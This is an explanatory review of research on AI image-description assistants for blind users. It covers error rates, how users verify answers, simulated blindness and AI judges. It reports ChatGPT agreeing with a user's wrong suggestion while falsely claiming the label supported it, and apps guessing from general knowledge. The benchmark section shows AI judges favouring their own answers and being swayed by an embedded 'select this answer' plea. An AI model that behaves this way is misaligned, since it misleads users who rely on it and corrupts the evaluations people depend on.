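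The review can't show whether blind participants reveal more failures than sighted ones. Eight of the 16 papers with blind or low-vision participants gave an example of a failure, compared with four of the 11 that tested only sighted people. The odds ratio is 1.75, with an interval of 0.4 to 8.4.

Two papers discussed what a failure would mean for the user. In one of them, Li and colleagues pointed out that their pedestrian-signal system had to be highly accurate because it had to detect red lights.

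### Two weeks of photographs and questions

Participants in the VisionPal diary study could report the consequences of failures themselves. One man asked about his seat on a plane and got the wrong number, which caused confusion during boarding. He gave the app the lowest satisfaction score.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran the study from October to December 2024, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They first counted the hallucinations in the app's opening descriptions. About 92 per cent (505) had none, 41 had one and four had two or more. In one of the worst, the app described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

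Participants went on to ask questions in 375 of the 551 diary entries. They asked 626 questions in all, and the researchers judged that the photographs contained enough evidence to answer 549.

| Reply to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Partially correct (something missing, nothing false) | 35 | 6% |
| Partially incorrect (true and false mixed) | 43 | 8% |
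| Incorrect | 79 | 14% |
| Abstained | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |
| No response because of a technical failure | 18 | 3% |

The study's figure of 22.2 per cent for incorrect answers combines the two rows with false information, which total 122 replies. That is 26 per cent of the 468 questions the app answered. Neither figure includes the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photographs, where any confident reply would have been a mistake.

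Participants most often asked the app to read text or graphics (156 questions), and these requests produced the most errors. The app gave false information in 54 cases (35 per cent) and abstained in another 28. It got addresses, cooking times, temperatures and portion sizes wrong, as well as the medicine doses described earlier. The error rate was also high, about a third, for questions about where things were, though participants asked only 21 of these.

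The app often refused to answer for the wrong reason. Most of its refusals to read text were of content the model treated as sensitive, but when text was illegible, it still tried to answer confidently. One man accidentally avoided a refusal by misspelling a request to describe someone. If the app refuses to read a blind person's private mail, they may have to show it to somebody else.

Participants nevertheless rated the app highly. In the 446 entries with a completed survey, satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5 and trust 3.76. Only 26 of the trust ratings (6 per cent) were below the middle of the scale. Low ratings typically followed an error that the participant had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person, so the averages are high partly because other errors went unnoticed.

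Some of this trust was justified. In an earlier diary study by the same group, which used an older captioning model, only 32 per cent of 316 descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. Satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5, and trust averaged 2.43 out of 4. The newer descriptions were far better, but people who learn to trust them may also trust the follow-up answers, which were much less accurate.

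### Why a test of descriptions would have missed these errors

VisionPal's descriptions scored well partly because the researchers counted hallucinations but not omissions. The description "a box of tablets" would get full marks even if the user needed to know the dose.

The model could also limit its descriptions to whatever was easiest to see, but users decided what to ask in follow-up questions. They asked how many grams of sugar a serving contained, whether a sausage was cooked and whether a shirt was clean. The app answered 77 per cent of questions about visual features correctly, 68 per cent of requests to confirm something and 58 per cent of requests to identify something. For text, only 41 per cent of answers were at least partially correct and contained nothing false.

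A benchmark with questions would have caught more of these errors if its designers had thought of similar questions. But the purpose of a question can be hard to guess from a photograph. One participant asked whether there was a patch of dirt next to the pavement to find out if someone had collected the furniture he had left there.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from how developers train models. People tend to reward replies that seem helpful and dislike admissions of uncertainty, so training on their ratings may favour plausible guesses. The researchers also cite evidence that models become less reliable as conversations get longer. Length is unlikely to be the main reason here, because the average conversation had only 1.7 questions. A simpler explanation is that answering the questions was harder than writing the descriptions. Researchers could test this by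 asking the model the same questions at the start of a conversation.

The design of the study also affected the results. The researchers limited the first description to one sentence partly to encourage questions, so users of an app with longer descriptions might need to ask fewer. Six of the 20 participants asked half of the questions, and all 20 had used similar apps before. They knew the researchers would see their photographs, and some were travelling for the holidays. The error rate could be quite different for beginners or people with other habits.

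### What went wrong with Be My AI

The University of Maryland study that Mirchandani reported in October 2026, *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examined the commercial app Be My AI. Eleven blind people used it for five tasks in a laboratory and then for ten days in their own lives. They had 418 conversations with it, 363 of them recorded in diaries during the ten days.

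The participants used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app, which the researchers describe as built on state-of-the-art language models. These version numbers don't identify the model the app used, and the researchers didn't know whether Be My Eyes had added its own instructions. This makes the cause of an error harder to determine here than in VisionPal.

Participants reported that most uses succeeded. The researchers sorted the diary conversations into 286 short successful ones, 53 unsuccessful ones of short to medium length, and 24 long ones with mixed results. The success rate was between 79 and 85 per cent, depending on whether the mixed ones count as successes. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports a similar rate for LifeInsight, a question-answering prototype. Thirteen blind and low-vision people tried it in six set scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81 per cent) succeeded.

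These rates look much better than VisionPal's 57 per cent of correct answers, but the Be My AI figure measures whether participants judged that they had reached their goal, which they could do even after several bad replies. They could also report success without realising that an answer was wrong. A few accepted incorrect readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. Politeness may also have raised the rate. In the laboratory, one woman told the app that its description was helpful, although she couldn't find the door from its replies alone.

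Many of the problems involved descriptions that were accurate but too long. In a typical diary conversation, the participant entered 10 words and the app produced 160. Be My AI described the whole photograph before it accepted a question, and six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. A woman looking for her television remote had to listen to a description of everything else in the picture, when she only needed to know that the remote wasn't there so that she could take the next photograph sooner.

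The app also gave positions that were hard to use, such as "top left of the image", because users couldn't see the image. Participants wanted directions relative to their own hand or body, or to something whose position they already knew. One woman was looking for an object, and the app described what was around it only after she explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame.

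In other cases the photograph didn't show what the person needed. One participant tried many angles and distances and still couldn't get a clear picture of a bottle. Another took three photographs of a razor's box without capturing the instructions, then gave up. When participants asked how to take a better picture, the app gave general advice, such as holding the camera steady, which often didn't address the problem. Taking more photographs solved 66 per cent of the cases in which information was missing or unreadable. One woman needed ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her fridge. A test with one photograph per question would count all of these cases as failures but wouldn't measure the effort of trying again.

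Be My AI made factual errors too. It read the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, a date the owner knew was too early. It gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and corrected this after the customer asked whether the label showed $69.99. The researchers couldn't tell whether the app had checked the photograph again or just repeated the price he suggested. When a participant tried to read a large restaurant menu, the app repeatedly left out whole sections.

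People's questions had changed since the VizWiz app of the 2010s. In a sample of VizWiz questions, 44 per cent were about what something was, compared with 9 per cent in the Be My AI diaries, probably because Be My AI's opening description had already named the object. In about 10 per cent of the diary conversations, people asked Be My AI where something was or which way to turn, although the app's terms of service state that it isn't a mobility aid. The VizWiz sample had no questions of this kind. A test set built from the older questions would therefore give too much weight to naming things and too little to finding them.

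The diaries contain few difficult situations. Participants were not in a hurry in 85 per cent of the conversations and were in familiar places in 88 per cent. They may have avoided the app when they were rushed or somewhere unfamiliar because its replies were long or unreliable. If so, the diaries understate how often it would fail in those situations. The researchers had also taught the participants ways to steer the app's replies that most new users wouldn't know.

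Interviews point to some of the same problems. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI and analyzed the app's descriptions. It found that the app hallucinated, often failed to recognize what users wanted, and misinterpreted social situations and people's identities. Interviews can't show how often such errors happen, because people choose which ones to recount.

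### Silence, guesses and agreement in live video

Live video lets people adjust the camera while they talk instead of retaking photographs. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), six blind people and two with low vision tried ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Each participant spent two hours, accompanied by two researchers, on tasks such as sorting spray bottles and finding an umbrella, a lift or a sheltered bench.

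ChatGPT did well when the camera had a clear view of something that wasn't moving. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it helped one man tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare. A woman with some sight in one eye reached a building's entrance after ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area.

ChatGPT failed when participants wanted it to speak without being asked again. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but he turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One woman ended up asking eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see the umbrella. A test that attaches a question to each video clip would miss this failure, because the question prompts a reply.

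ChatGPT also filled gaps with general knowledge. When a participant asked for the ingredients on two seasoning bottles, it listed what such seasonings usually contain, even after she said she meant the ones on the bottles. When another participant asked about the calories in juice cartons, it answered that a serving typically has 150 to 170, but the cartons in that task had 35 or 100. It told a woman facing a wooden door that the lift should be behind it, then said it had assumed this from typical building layouts.

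The apps sometimes changed their answers to match what the user suggested. ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was peppermint citrus, ChatGPT switched to that answer, claimed that the label supported it and apologised for its first answer. Be My AI also agreed with the price suggested by the user with the dog bed, though that price was correct. A follow-up question is therefore a poor check if it includes a possible answer.

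ChatGPT often responded as if the participants could see. It asked one participant whether she could read the ingredients off the label, and advised another to check a sign or ask someone nearby. Several participants told it that they were blind, but this rarely led to more suitable guidance. It also sometimes misled people with encouragement, telling them they were almost there when it had sent them the wrong way. One woman worried that someone might hear this just before stepping off an edge.

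Even the safety warning was inaccessible to screen readers, which read a phone's display aloud. When the video mode opened, the screen briefly displayed a warning not to rely on the mode for live navigation or for decisions affecting the user's health or safety. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this fault. One blind tester with a screen reader could have found it, but only if somebody had told them there was a warning to look for.

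The study gives examples of failures but no failure rate. The researchers chose the tasks, helped when participants asked and stepped in when safety required it, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to someone walking alone. At the time, the feature required an expensive subscription and had daily usage limits, which made it difficult to study everyday use.

### Harm reported in a national survey

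Surveys can reach many more people than diary studies, but they rely on what people noticed and remember. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States, with and without disabilities, between 1 July and 15 October 2025. It published the main results in *The AI Quagmire* in March 2026, and Hanuschock and Silverman analysed the answers about image description in August.

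Blind and low-vision users reported harm from a mistake more than twice as often as sighted users (21 per cent against 9). This may be because they have more difficulty checking the output and use it for more serious tasks, but it may also be because they use the tools more often. About half of them had AI describe something at least once a day, compared with 9 per cent of the sighted users. Their risk of harm per use might therefore be no higher, but the survey didn't measure it.

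Some of the reported harms were near misses. One respondent used AI to help read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The AI's information would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the respondent checked with a person first. An evaluation that recorded only the final tax return would have missed the error, as well as the time and privacy the respondent lost by getting help.

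Among disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, 68 per cent considered the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59 per cent of users without disabilities. The difference may reflect which tools they used and what they used them for. People who can see the picture may also notice more of the mistakes.

One respondent also reported that their software sometimes couldn't read barcodes on packages from discount stores such as Aldi. A developer who tests only well-known brands could easily miss this problem, which would matter a lot to someone on a low income.

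The survey's respondents described whatever tools they had used, possibly over several years, so the 21 per cent isn't an error rate for any particular product.

### How current is this evidence?

A brief search in December 2026 found no field study of a camera-based assistant running on a model released that year. Such studies take time to publish. The VisionPal diaries ended in December 2024, but the results appeared in April 2026, after developers had moved on to newer models.

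In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people compared a prototype with GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They typed questions as if they were in a given place instead of photographing their own surroundings. They rated both systems 4.1 out of 5 for helping them imagine the environment, but these ratings don't measure whether the answers were true.

In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a field study, 12 people with low vision used an augmented-reality navigation app for a week. The app adds visual cues to help people use the sight they have, so the results are of little use for judging spoken answers. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes another diary study, in which eight blind people spent three weeks with an AI agent that operated a computer for them. GPT-5 succeeded on 52.5 per cent of the commands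 that the researchers evaluated, but it was working with software on a screen rather than a camera's view of the user's surroundings.

| Study | System | Blind or low-vision people | Setting | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | VisionPal, with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 20 | Daily life, two weeks | They checked answers against the photographs |
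| Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues | Be My AI 6.0 to 6.3 | 11 | Laboratory, then daily life for ten days | Participants reported whether they reached their goal |
| Chang and colleagues | ChatGPT Advanced Voice with Video | 8 | Set tasks with researchers present | They observed failures but gave no overall rate |
| *Audo-Sight* | A prototype and GPT-5 | 8 | Typed questions about given places | Participants rated the replies |
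| Hanuschock and Silverman | Whatever respondents used | 290 | Survey | Respondents recalled harmful mistakes |

The best current models probably have lower error rates than those measured in 2024. But *Humanity's First Exam* found that the leading models of late 2026 still made most of their mistakes in visual perception, so some of the errors in the diaries are likely to still occur, though less often.

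Other failures came from the design of the app, and a better model wouldn't necessarily fix them. An app that describes the whole photograph before it accepts a question wastes the user's time even if the description is accurate. A safety warning that a screen reader can't access stays inaccessible until somebody changes the interface.

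## Can blind users tell when the system is wrong?

Blind users often can't tell when the system is wrong. In one experiment, blind and low-vision people noticed about half of an app's errors, and when they missed one, they were usually confident in the answer. Evaluations that rely only on users' opinions are therefore unreliable. Someone who can't see the scene may rate a false answer highly, so satisfaction scores can hide errors, just as accuracy scores can. VisionPal's users, for example, mostly trusted it, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues could measure its error rate only by checking the answers against the photographs.

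In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 600 VizWiz questions from six models and from people experienced in describing images. Blind and low-vision evaluators found both the human and the AI answers plausible, although the AI answers often included false details. These evaluators also tended to rate incorrect answers as more plausible than sighted evaluators did. For 230 of the questions, the photograph was unsuitable or didn't show the answer. Google's Gemini stated that it couldn't answer in only 14 per cent of these cases, compared with 56 per cent for the human experts. Evaluators can't tell from plausibility alone that the remaining answers are guesses, because guesses can be plausible.

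### How many errors do people notice?

Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured this in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people an app that recognised 15 grocery items, some of which felt alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants photographed every item twice at home. After each label, they told the researchers whether they thought it was right and how certain they were. The app was right 76 per cent of the time.

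| Label | Participant's judgement | Average trials per person | Share in which they were certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted it | 21.83 | 90% |
| Wrong | Accepted it | 3.67 | 84% |
| Wrong | Rejected it | 3.17 | 76% |
| Correct | Rejected it | 0.83 | 40% |

On average, participants noticed 49 per cent of the errors. With only 12 people, the 95 per cent interval is wide, about 29 to 69 per cent. They were almost as certain when they accepted a wrong label as when they accepted a correct one.

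On average, the participants' checking reduced the share of wrong labels from about 23 per cent of all labels to 14 per cent of those they accepted (3.67 out of 25.5). When they rejected a label, they were right about four times in five (3.17 out of 4). A user's complaint is therefore good evidence of an error, but users miss enough errors that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of accuracy.

Participants didn't get better at noticing errors with practice. They noticed 51 per cent in the first round and 46 per cent in the second, which is not a significant difference, though they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, even though participants missed about half of them, so asking people whether they can spot errors can't replace testing whether they do.

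The rate in daily life could be higher or lower. Participants knew they were looking for errors and had heard the list of 15 items, which probably made them more alert than usual. But at home, people know what they bought and can open a packet to smell it. The app was also much simpler than current assistants, whose long descriptions may contain one false detail among many true ones, because it gave only a single label.

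Earlier research on social media captions found that people explained errors away. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatic captions, after warning them that some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One woman suggested that an older man on a skateboard would fit the message. She had said she normally asked her daughter to check a picture before sharing it, but admitted she would probably have shared this one.

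In a seven-day diary study, visually impaired people didn't fully trust automatic descriptions when sharing their own photos on Facebook, and still preferred help from a sighted person (*The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences*, 2018).

### How blind people check an answer

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people about how they verify their apps' output. All but one had no sight or only light perception. The participants had developed several methods, each of which catches some errors but misses others.

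**Blind users can sometimes catch errors by touch, sound or smell.** One participant could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another heard the system describe a package as possibly an ice pop, but could feel three corn cobs inside. These checks can't distinguish two cans of the same size and weight, and they don't work for print or for anything out of reach.

Blind users can catch some errors by using what they already know. People who use text readers learn that "dot corn" means "dot com". One participant realised that Be My AI was wrong about the drinks in a familiar bar because it listed brands the bar didn't sell. But prior knowledge doesn't help when several answers are equally likely. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as 1 October instead of 10 January, and an October deadline doesn't sound odd.

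**Taking another photograph** can fix a bad camera angle. If the answer changes, at least one of the two is wrong, but the user can't tell which from the change alone. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants became less sure of her judgement when the app changed its answer in the second round. Getting the same answer twice doesn't prove it correct, since a model can repeat its mistake.

Users can try to check one app's description with a second app. One person photographed a room with two apps, and one app described a clock where the other described a hat. Another person couldn't use Seeing AI to check Be My AI's account of the buttons on a grill, because the buttons had symbols instead of text. Two apps may also share a weakness. Garg and colleagues noted in 2025 that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT, the three tools their respondents used most, all ran on similar models from OpenAI. Agreement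 between them was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked separately.

**Asking a sighted person** is usually the best check, but someone has to be available, and the user may have to show them private information. One teacher waited for colleagues to finish a conversation before asking whether the staff room really had a vending machine, as Be My AI had correctly reported. In Garg and colleagues' survey, more than half of the 86 respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

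People can sometimes test an answer by acting on it. The same teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number of a work phone, called it, and reached the school counsellor instead. Calling a wrong number did little harm, but testing a medicine dose this way could be dangerous.

Interviews can't show how well these methods work overall, because participants can describe only the errors they noticed, whether at the time or later.

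### Errors that sound right

All of these checks compare the answer with something the person already knows or can find out. An absurd answer, such as advice to chew a skin cream, fails the comparison immediately. But if the app reads 100 mg as 200 mg, the user has no reason to check, because the box feels the same for either strength and both may exist.

People may discover such errors only through their consequences. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents used a lotion after an app misidentified its variety, and didn't know it had left a white cast on her skin until someone told her. Another called the pharmacy because a prescription was taking suspiciously long to finish.

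Finding plausible errors reliably requires checking the app's answer against something other than the user's impression or the app itself. In daily life, this could be a pharmacist's record or a radio-tagged label, which some respondents used for their medicines. In a study, somebody has to establish what the label says.

Without such a record, a product can seem to improve while becoming more dangerous. Suppose an app gives 100 answers, of which ten are absurdly wrong and ten are plausibly wrong, and users notice and report only the ten absurd ones. If a new version gives 15 wrong answers in 100, all plausible, users would report none. Accuracy would have risen from 80 to 85 per cent, and satisfaction would probably have risen too, but users would now believe 15 wrong answers instead of ten.

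### Do warnings help?

An app could warn users when it is unsure. MacLeod and colleagues tested different wordings in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some captions emphasised the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). When a caption didn't fit its tweet, emphasising the chance of error reduced trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Using numbers rather than words in the warning made no significant difference.

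The warnings did not reduce trust in captions that fitted their tweets, and MacLeod and colleagues considered this a good result. But at least two of those four captions were wrong. One, below a tweet about wildlife photographs, described two otters as a bear, and another mistook basil for broccoli. MacLeod and colleagues didn't report trust in these two captions separately, but their results give no sign that a warning helps people doubt a plausible error. Warnings also depend on the system's confidence estimate, which can be badly wrong. The system was 98 per cent confident that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse.

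Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about confidence ratings. One wanted a percentage to know when to find a human reader. Another doubted that an app could calculate one without the original document to compare its reading against. A third saw no use for the extra information because, in their view, the app either worked or it didn't.

Users get a clearer signal when the system declines to answer. Hong and Kacorri's app answered "Don't know" when its confidence was below a set level, which happened 216 times. In more than half of these cases, participants turned the object to show the camera another side. But this helps only with errors where the system's confidence is low, and all the wrong labels in the experiment had passed the confidence test.

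Comparing descriptions from several models is another way to find doubtful claims. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked three models to describe each of nine difficult images three times. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then looked for unreliable claims in a single description, a list of all nine descriptions of an image, or a summary of where those descriptions agreed and disagreed.

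Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description and 2.62 with the summary, or 4.9 times as many. With the summary, they also rated the descriptions less reliable, at 3.93 out of 7 compared with 5.78. Total false alarms rose from 5 to 13, but correct detections of false or unverifiable claims rose from 18 to 91, so false alarms became a smaller share of what people flagged.

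The figure of 4.9 probably overstates the benefit. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, so there are more errors to find, and the researchers didn't report what share participants caught. The researchers also chose difficult images and gave participants up to four minutes for each, far longer than most people would spend on a label. Still, 14 of the 15 participants preferred having the variations, and they might need them. Given a single description of a chart, one participant judged it very reliable because it sounded factual and never hedged, but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

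Disagreement between models is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Participants doubted some correct details because only one model had mentioned them. Comparing models also cannot reveal an error that they all share. This matters for plausible errors, because every model may misread a blurred "100" as "200".

Other ways of encouraging doubt have similar limits. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, a tool for exploring an image by touch, which made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Users trusted VIA-Agent, the live-video app that hedges its less certain claims, more with its rules about certainty than without them. More scepticism or more trust is an improvement only if it leads people to doubt the wrong answers and believe the right ones.

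### The same ten uses, scored three ways

Suppose a blind woman uses an assistant ten times. A researcher records whether each answer was correct, and she reports whether she was satisfied.

| Number of uses | Example | Accuracy alone | Satisfaction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It reads the right cooking time | Correct | Satisfied | Success |
| 2 | It describes a can but not the flavour she asked for | Correct | Dissatisfied | True but unhelpful |
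| 1 | It tells her to chew a skin cream | Wrong | Dissatisfied | Error noticed |
| 2 | It reads 100 mg as 200 mg | Wrong | Satisfied | Error missed |
| **Total: 10** | | **7 correct** | **7 satisfied** | **5 successes, 2 missed errors** |

Accuracy and satisfaction are both 70 per cent, but the matching scores don't confirm each other. Only half of the uses succeeded, and two errors were missed. The number of missed errors can't be worked out from the totals, because seven correct answers and seven satisfied responses are consistent with anything from zero to three. To count them, the researcher has to link the two records for each use.

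Satisfaction is still worth measuring. Without it, the two unhelpful answers would count as successes. It just can't replace a check of the facts.

### What a study has to record

Even the last column doesn't show whether anyone came to harm. The woman might have taken the wrong dose, or she might have been satisfied with a quick answer but called the pharmacy anyway. To tell these cases apart, a study has to collect five things for each use:

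- **The image**, which shows whether the camera captured the information she needed.
- **The correct answer**, from someone who can check the object itself if the photograph doesn't settle the question.
- **The system's answer**, in its exact words, because a single digit can matter.
- **The user's belief**, including how certain she is, before anyone tells her the truth.
- **The user's action**, such as taking the tablets, trying another photograph or asking somebody.

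Existing studies usually lack at least one of these. Hong and Kacorri recorded the first four, but nothing depended on whether participants had the right can, so there was no real action to observe. The VisionPal diaries contain the photographs, the answers and a trust rating for each completed survey, but not whether the participant believed each answer. Asking people afterwards what they would normally do is a weak substitute for observing what they do, as shown by the woman who always checked with her daughter.

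## Can blindfolded volunteers, AI judges or simulated users stand in for blind people?

Substitutes for blind testers can reveal some faults in an AI vision assistant, but the evidence so far doesn't show that any of them can predict how well it will work for blind people. Recording what blind users believe and do takes far longer than scoring stored photographs, so researchers sometimes blindfold sighted volunteers, have an AI model grade the assistant's answers, or have a language model play the user.

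### Blindfolded volunteers

Some studies use blindfolded volunteers in place of blind testers, often in trials of navigation aids. A volunteer who has just put on a blindfold has few of the skills that blind people use in place of sight. Zandi and colleagues describe how cane users can feel the texture of the ground, changes in level and obstacles through the cane. Blind walkers also listen to echoes and to the traffic moving alongside them to learn about things outside a camera's view.

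A test with blindfolded people can make a device look more useful than it is. Suppose a corridor has eight obstacles on the ground and two at head height, and a device warns only of the ones on the ground. A blindfolded volunteer without a cane might hit all ten obstacles without the device and two with it. A blind person with a cane might hit the same two with or without the device, because a cane finds things on the ground but misses those at head height. The device would seem to prevent eight collisions in the test, but it would prevent none for the blind cane users it was made for.

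A test with blindfolded volunteers can also miss a harmful design. Constant spoken warnings may not bother a volunteer who isn't listening to the traffic, but they can drown out sounds that a blind pedestrian needs. The test can also make a good device look bad. Someone unused to walking without sight may drift off course after a clear instruction, and the researchers may blame the instruction.

Ahmadi and colleagues consider blindfolded testing inappropriate. They argue that volunteers know they will see again, so the tests miss the long-term and psychological effects of sight loss. A blindfold also simulates only one level of vision, although many users have some sight. They warn that the results can be invalid and even discriminatory.

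Wearing a blindfold may also lead designers to underestimate blind people. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026), a paper about designing for people with conditions such as ADHD and dyslexia, cites research in which simulating a disability led people to judge disabled people as less capable. A likely reason is that a blindfolded volunteer experiences the first awkward minutes of blindness but not the competence that comes with years of practice. A team that relies on this experience may design for users who are less capable than blind people actually are.

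Some studies mix blind and blindfolded participants. Zandi and colleagues confirmed that blind or low-vision people took part in five navigation studies. Of the 82 participants in those studies, 21 (26 per cent) were blindfolded, 16 of the 36 in one study and five of the ten in another. (Zandi and colleagues write that only one of the five studies had no blindfolded substitutes, but they describe all 12 volunteers in a second study as blind or visually impaired.) The 26 per cent doesn't represent the whole field, because it leaves out studies that tested only blindfolded people.

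Mixing blind and blindfolded participants matters most when a paper reports a single average for both. In the study with 36 participants, 44 per cent of the results in such an average would come from blindfolded people. Reporting the groups separately would be more accurate, and would also show whether blindfolded people perform like blind people on the same task.

### Simulated low vision

Researchers can also simulate partial sight with goggles, filters or a screen that follows the volunteer's eyes and hides part of the picture. This is common in research on extended reality, which includes virtual-reality headsets and glasses that add images to what the wearer sees. *A systematic review of extended reality (XR)* (Kasowski, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) examined 227 studies on vision loss, and 76 of them (33 per cent) measured how blind or low-vision people performed.

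The share depended on the study's purpose. Of the 90 studies of how people with low vision perceive things, 79 used simulations, but 87 per cent of the studies of low-vision aids involved people with low vision. The review covered only technology that gives visual output, so these figures don't apply to assistants that speak.

Simulated and real sight loss can be compared directly in research on eye movements. People with macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, gradually learn to look with another part of it. Sighted volunteers with a simulated blind spot began to do this within about three hours in some studies, but never did in others. Kasowski and colleagues conclude that the change happens much faster in sighted volunteers than in patients.

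One reason may be that the simulations are too obvious. They often cover the centre of the picture with a grey disc, so volunteers can see that something is hidden, whereas people with macular degeneration are often unaware of their blind spot. This could affect a test of an AI assistant, because a volunteer who sees a grey disc over a label knows to ask what is under it, while a patient may not realise that any text is missing. The volunteers are also typically in their twenties, and most people with macular degeneration are much older.

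Simulation is easier to defend when very few people have the condition being simulated. Only six of the 61 studies on visual implants, which restore a crude form of sight, recruited people who had one. In one simulation, sighted volunteers learned to scan the picture by moving their heads, and made out finer detail than the simulated implant's resolution should have allowed. The simulation reproduced a strategy that researchers had already seen in real implant users.

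Danger is a weaker reason for using sighted volunteers, because a simulated environment can be safe for people with real sight loss. In one study in the review, 12 people with low vision practised deciding when to cross a street, four of them at real streets and eight at virtual ones. Before training, more than half of their decisions were unsafe. After training, over 90 per cent of their decisions at real streets were safe, and the virtual training worked about as well as the real training.

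People with sight loss can also check whether a simulation is realistic. For *VIP-Sim* (2025), a tool for designers, researchers interviewed people with vision impairments about how well it matched what they see. Such checks matter because there are no standard protocols for simulating different diseases and levels of impairment, as Lanca and Volcic (2025) point out in *How to simulate visual impairment for research in visual perception?* Two laboratories that both report testing with "moderate low vision" may therefore have simulated quite different impairments.

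### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that marks an assistant's answers in place of people. Developers give it the video, the question and the answer, and ask it to score the answer, compare it with another or identify its faults. It can mark thousands of answers overnight, and developers can use its marks to train new models. If it misses one kind of fault, the published scores may not reflect that fault, and training on its marks may reinforce it.

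Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark *VIABLE* to test the AI judges. They started with 10,595 questions about videos of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects, each with a good reference answer. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then inserted one or two of 12 kinds of fault into these answers, for example by leaving out a seating area or falsely stating that a path was safe. Two of the researchers checked 200 altered samples. The intended fault was present in 94.8 per cent, and 6.8 per cent also had an unintended one.

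The judge had to name the kind of fault, and could make two guesses when there was only one fault. In other tests, it chose between two answers, then chose again with their order reversed. The last three columns below show how often it picked the worse or suspect answer both times.

| Judge | Named a single fault | Named both of two faults | Chose a padded answer over a concise one | Chose its own answer over the reference | Chose a faulty answer with an added plea such as "select this answer" |
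|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 2.9% | 94.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 4.1% | 73.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 3.7% | 30.2% | 87.8% | 47.2% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1% | 2.8% | 80.3% | 70.7% | 59.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 1.2% | 19.2% | 14.8% | 33.5% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The bottom row shows what random guessing would achieve and isn't from the benchmark. Two random guesses among 12 kinds of fault would include the right one 2/12 of the time. There are 66 possible pairs of faults. Choosing at random would favour the same answer both times in a quarter of cases.

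GPT-5.4 did about three times as well as chance on single faults but missed nearly half of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude were both weak at recognising omitted evidence, contradictions within an answer and failures to ask for clarification. Their weakness at recognising omissions is particularly serious because omissions were the most common error in Garg and colleagues' survey of blind users.

It is easier to notice that one answer is worse than another than to name what is wrong with it. When GPT-5.4 compared each reference answer with a faulty copy twice, it chose the reference both times in 65.4 per cent of pairs. The judge may therefore be more useful for ranking systems than for diagnosing their faults, though it still failed to choose the reference both times in about a third of pairs.

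GPT-5.4 may have chosen its own answers 94.2 per cent of the time partly because they were sometimes better than the reference answers. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a much weaker judge, also chose its own answers 87.8 per cent of the time, so quality probably isn't the whole explanation. To separate quality from bias, people who had seen the videos would have to compare the same pairs of answers. Until someone does this, developers should avoid using a model to judge its own answers.

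The smaller judges' higher scores for padded answers are also a problem, because many blind users complain about long answers. Training an assistant with MiniCPM-V4.5-8B as the judge could lead it to give longer answers, which would raise its score but make it more tiresome to use.

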